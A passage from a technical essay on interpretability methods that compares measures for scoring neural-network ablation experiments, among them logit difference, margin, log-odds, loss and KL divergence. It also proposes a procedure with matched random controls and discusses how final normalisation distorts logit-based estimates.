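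- It should have a known value at chance, so that the experimenter can tell how much of the network's ability is left.

In the table, $V$ is the number of possible answers and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the intact network's probabilities. The last column assumes that the damaged network gives every answer the same probability.

| Measure | Linear in contributions? | Where it saturates | Separate values | Value at uniform guessing |
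|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | yes, up to the final normalisation | nowhere | one per pair of answers | 0 |
| Logit margin | yes, until the runner-up changes | nowhere | one per output | 0 |
| Log-odds | nearly, if one rival dominates | nowhere | one per output | $-\log(V-1)$ |
| Loss | only when the answer is badly wrong | when confidently right | one per token, usually averaged | $\log V$ |
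| KL divergence | no | near a confident intact network | one per token, without a direction | $\log V - H(p)$ |
| Worst-token loss | no, and bends when the worst token changes | when every token is confidently right | one per answer | $\log V$ |

Logit difference is the best choice for testing additivity, provided the experimenter has chosen the right alternative. The margin is always the lead over the strongest alternative, so it can show an interaction even when the effects on each logit add. Suppose the right answer leads X by 5 logits and Y by 6, and each of two components holds Y down by 3. Removing either component cuts the lead over Y to 3, so the margin falls by 2, from 5 to 3. Removing both cuts the lead over Y to 0, so the margin falls by 5, which is more than the sum of the separate drops, although the lead over Y fell by exactly 3 for each component. Storing the logits of all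 the plausible answers avoids having to choose an alternative in advance, because the experimenter can compute every difference later and take the smallest as the margin.

Log-odds compare the correct answer with a smooth combination of all the alternatives, instead of only the strongest one. They therefore bend less abruptly than the margin when the runner-up changes, and they also show when a damaged network starts to favour an unrelated token. But their value at chance depends on which answers they cover. Uniform guessing gives −1.1 among four options and −10.4 over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a curve should use the same set of answers throughout.

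Guessing with unequal logits gives an average margin below 0, so shuffling the answer key is a more dependable check for chance. Once the margins for the real answers are no higher than those for answers taken from other questions, the network has lost whatever information it had about the answers.

KL divergence has a less obvious weakness at the start of the curve. *Learning to Infer* (2026) derives a bound that applies when no logit changes by more than $c$:

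$$D_{\text{KL}} \le e^{2c}\left(1-\max_v p_v\right).$$

If the intact network assigns 99.9% probability to its top answer, changing each logit by up to 1 can produce a KL divergence of at most 0.0074 nats. In a two-way choice, the same changes could cut the logit margin from 6.9 to 4.9. A KL curve can therefore have a plateau for the same reason as a loss curve. KL divergence is still useful as a check for changes that the experimenter did not think to measure.

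Worst-token loss is best reserved for long answers in which every token must be correct. The lowest logit margin among the answer's tokens keeps this requirement and doesn't saturate, but like worst-token loss, it changes slope abruptly when a different token becomes the weakest.

Some tasks have several right answers at once, like the legal moves in Othello. Each legal move can be scored by its logit minus the average logit of the illegal moves, so that a drop in one legal move's logit doesn't raise another's score.

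No single measure is enough, but plotting logit difference beside log-probability covers the main weakness of each.

### A procedure

An experiment built on these requirements could run as follows:

1. Choose the components, outputs, replacement values and scores, and decide how large an effect will count. Write all this down before the first ablation.
2. Include some outputs that should depend on the suspected shared state and some that should not, with similar margins in the intact network.
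3. Scale each component down gradually, replacing its output $h$ with $s\,h + (1-s)\,\tilde h$ as $s$ goes from 1 to 0, where $\tilde h$ is the replacement value. Record the logits for every output at each step.
4. Remove components cumulatively in many random orders, and keep a separate curve for each order.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random sets of the same number of components from the same layers.
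6. Plot the logit differences and margins of each output beside the loss, KL divergence and accuracy.
7. Fit additive contributions to some of the random sets and test them on the others.

Similar starting margins matter because a score that saturates responds differently depending on where it starts. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend the same precaution, which psychologists call matching. To compare forgetting in two groups, for example, researchers first give each person enough study time to reach the same level of recall. Wagenmakers and colleagues also suggest repeating the analysis on several plausible scales. If an interaction has the same direction in log-odds, loss and probability, the choice of scale is less likely to explain it.

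Gradual scaling gives a curve for each component instead of a single point, and supplies the intermediate strengths that double cancellation requires. It also shows whether a sudden drop at removal comes from a steep slope or only from the large step between full strength and zero. The replacement value still affects the result. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that swapping in a component's value from another input can reverse an answer when deleting the component does not. Suppose two components each add 2 logits to a base of −1, for a margin of 3. Deleting either one leaves a margin of 1, so the answer does not change. If each component's value on the other input is −2, swapping in that value for either one gives a margin of −1, and the answer changes. Each component therefore seems dispensable when deleted but decisive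 when swapped, even though the network has no backup mechanism.

Matched random sets are necessary because removing almost anything has some effect, and not always a harmful one. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, removed a group of nine heads from Pythia 1B, a small language model, and compared the change in loss with that from removing each of five random groups of nine. Removing the chosen group raised the loss by only 0.05 nats, but removing the random groups lowered it by 0.24 nats on average. Relative to that average, removing the chosen group was about 0.29 nats more harmful.

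The same experiment shows how a raw logit can mislead. The right token's logit fell by 3.00, which was 52 standard deviations further than in the random groups, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu takes this contrast as a sign that later parts of the network made up for the missing heads. A simpler possibility is that the logits of the whole vocabulary fell together, which would leave the predictions unchanged. The loss on a token is the logarithm of softmax's denominator minus the token's logit, so the logarithm of the denominator must have fallen by 2.95. Nearly all of the drop was therefore matched by a drop in the competing logits, and could be such a shift. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads did matter, but the drop in the logit doesn't measure how much. Logit differences would have cancelled any common shift. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping the average logit at zero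 for the same reason.

Five random groups are also too few. The chosen group would do more damage than all five by luck one time in six, compared with one time in 20 if there were 19 groups. Dividing the damage by the spread of so few controls can also mislead. In another of Xu's models, OLMo 1B, a rise in loss of 1.44 nats on ordinary text was 36 standard deviations, while a larger rise of 1.85 nats on artificial sequences was only 1.8, because the controls varied far more on those sequences. Experimenters should report the damage in logits or nats beside any such ratio.

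One reason to fix choices in advance is that an experimenter who looks for a sharp drop after seeing the curves can mistake a trend for a threshold and never discover the error. In Khemais's experiments on small transformers, the first 14 combinations of ablated components fell into two separate groups, one whose behaviour an additive model predicted well and one whose components interacted too strongly for it. When Khemais applied the same criterion to 25 further combinations, the gap between the groups filled in, leaving a strong trend (a rank correlation of −0.83) but no threshold.

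In one check in *Weight Patching* (2026), KL divergence and a measure of similarity between internal vectors identified nearly the same heads and neurons. Such agreement is reassuring about which components matter most, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of a curve, because two scores can rank every component identically while their curves bend in different places.

### Accuracy is what users care about

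Someone who wants to know how much of a network they can delete before it stops being useful should plot accuracy, for the reason Wei gave in defence of exact match. Users won't notice if every margin falls from 5 to 3.

That defence doesn't extend to claims about how a network works. Wagenmakers and colleagues make the same distinction in psychology. They agree that it is useful to know whether older people forget more of what they learned over a week, and object only when a researcher uses the finding to make a claim about the hidden process of forgetting.

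Recording margins is also practical even when accuracy is the goal, because accuracy can be computed from them later, while the margins themselves can't be recovered if only accuracy was recorded.

### Logits are not a natural scale either

The more serious objection is that preferring logits doesn't settle which scale is right. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that an additive pattern on a logit scale does not make other scales less valid, and that a single proper scale may not exist. In their example, a model's decisions depend on how fast evidence builds up. That rate might be a non-linear function of how fast neurons fire, so effects that are additive at one level would interact at the other.

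Networks are easier to study than memories in this respect, because researchers know exactly how a network's last step turns evidence into logits. But *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) points out that the normalisation just before the unembedding prevents researchers from reading directions in the residual stream directly as changes in the logits.

The distortion can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the correct token's logit with a linear estimate that holds the normalisation fixed. The average error was 49% of the average effect, and it fell to zero in a version of the network retrained to work without normalisation. But another linear approximation, which uses gradients to predict the effect of patching the residual stream, was no more accurate in the retrained network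 than in the original, so other non-linear steps must also limit its accuracy. Khemais derives one way that damage spreads inside a layer. Removing a head changes the input to the normalisation before the same layer's MLP, which changes the MLP's output even if the experimenter never touches the MLP.

Experimenters can undo the final normalisation fairly easily if it only divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. They record the size at every step and multiply the logit difference by it. Suppose the vector holds 12 units of evidence for the right answer over one rival and has a size of 4, giving a logit difference of 3. Removing a component takes away 2 units of evidence but halves the size, so the logit difference rises to 10/2 = 5, and removing a helpful component appears to improve the answer. Multiplying by the recorded sizes gives 12 before the removal and 10 after, which shows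 the loss of 2 units. This correction doesn't undo earlier normalisation layers or attention's softmax, so experimenters still need to test whether effects add up across the whole network.

This objection applies less to the number of outputs that a component affects than to the shape of a curve. Rescaling a measure can make a gradual change look abrupt, but it doesn't alter which outputs changed, as long as it preserves order and does not saturate. The effective number $N_{\text{eff}}$ does depend somewhat on the scale, because it depends on the relative sizes of the changes. Comparing it with the values for matched random sets, on the same scale, removes most of that dependence.
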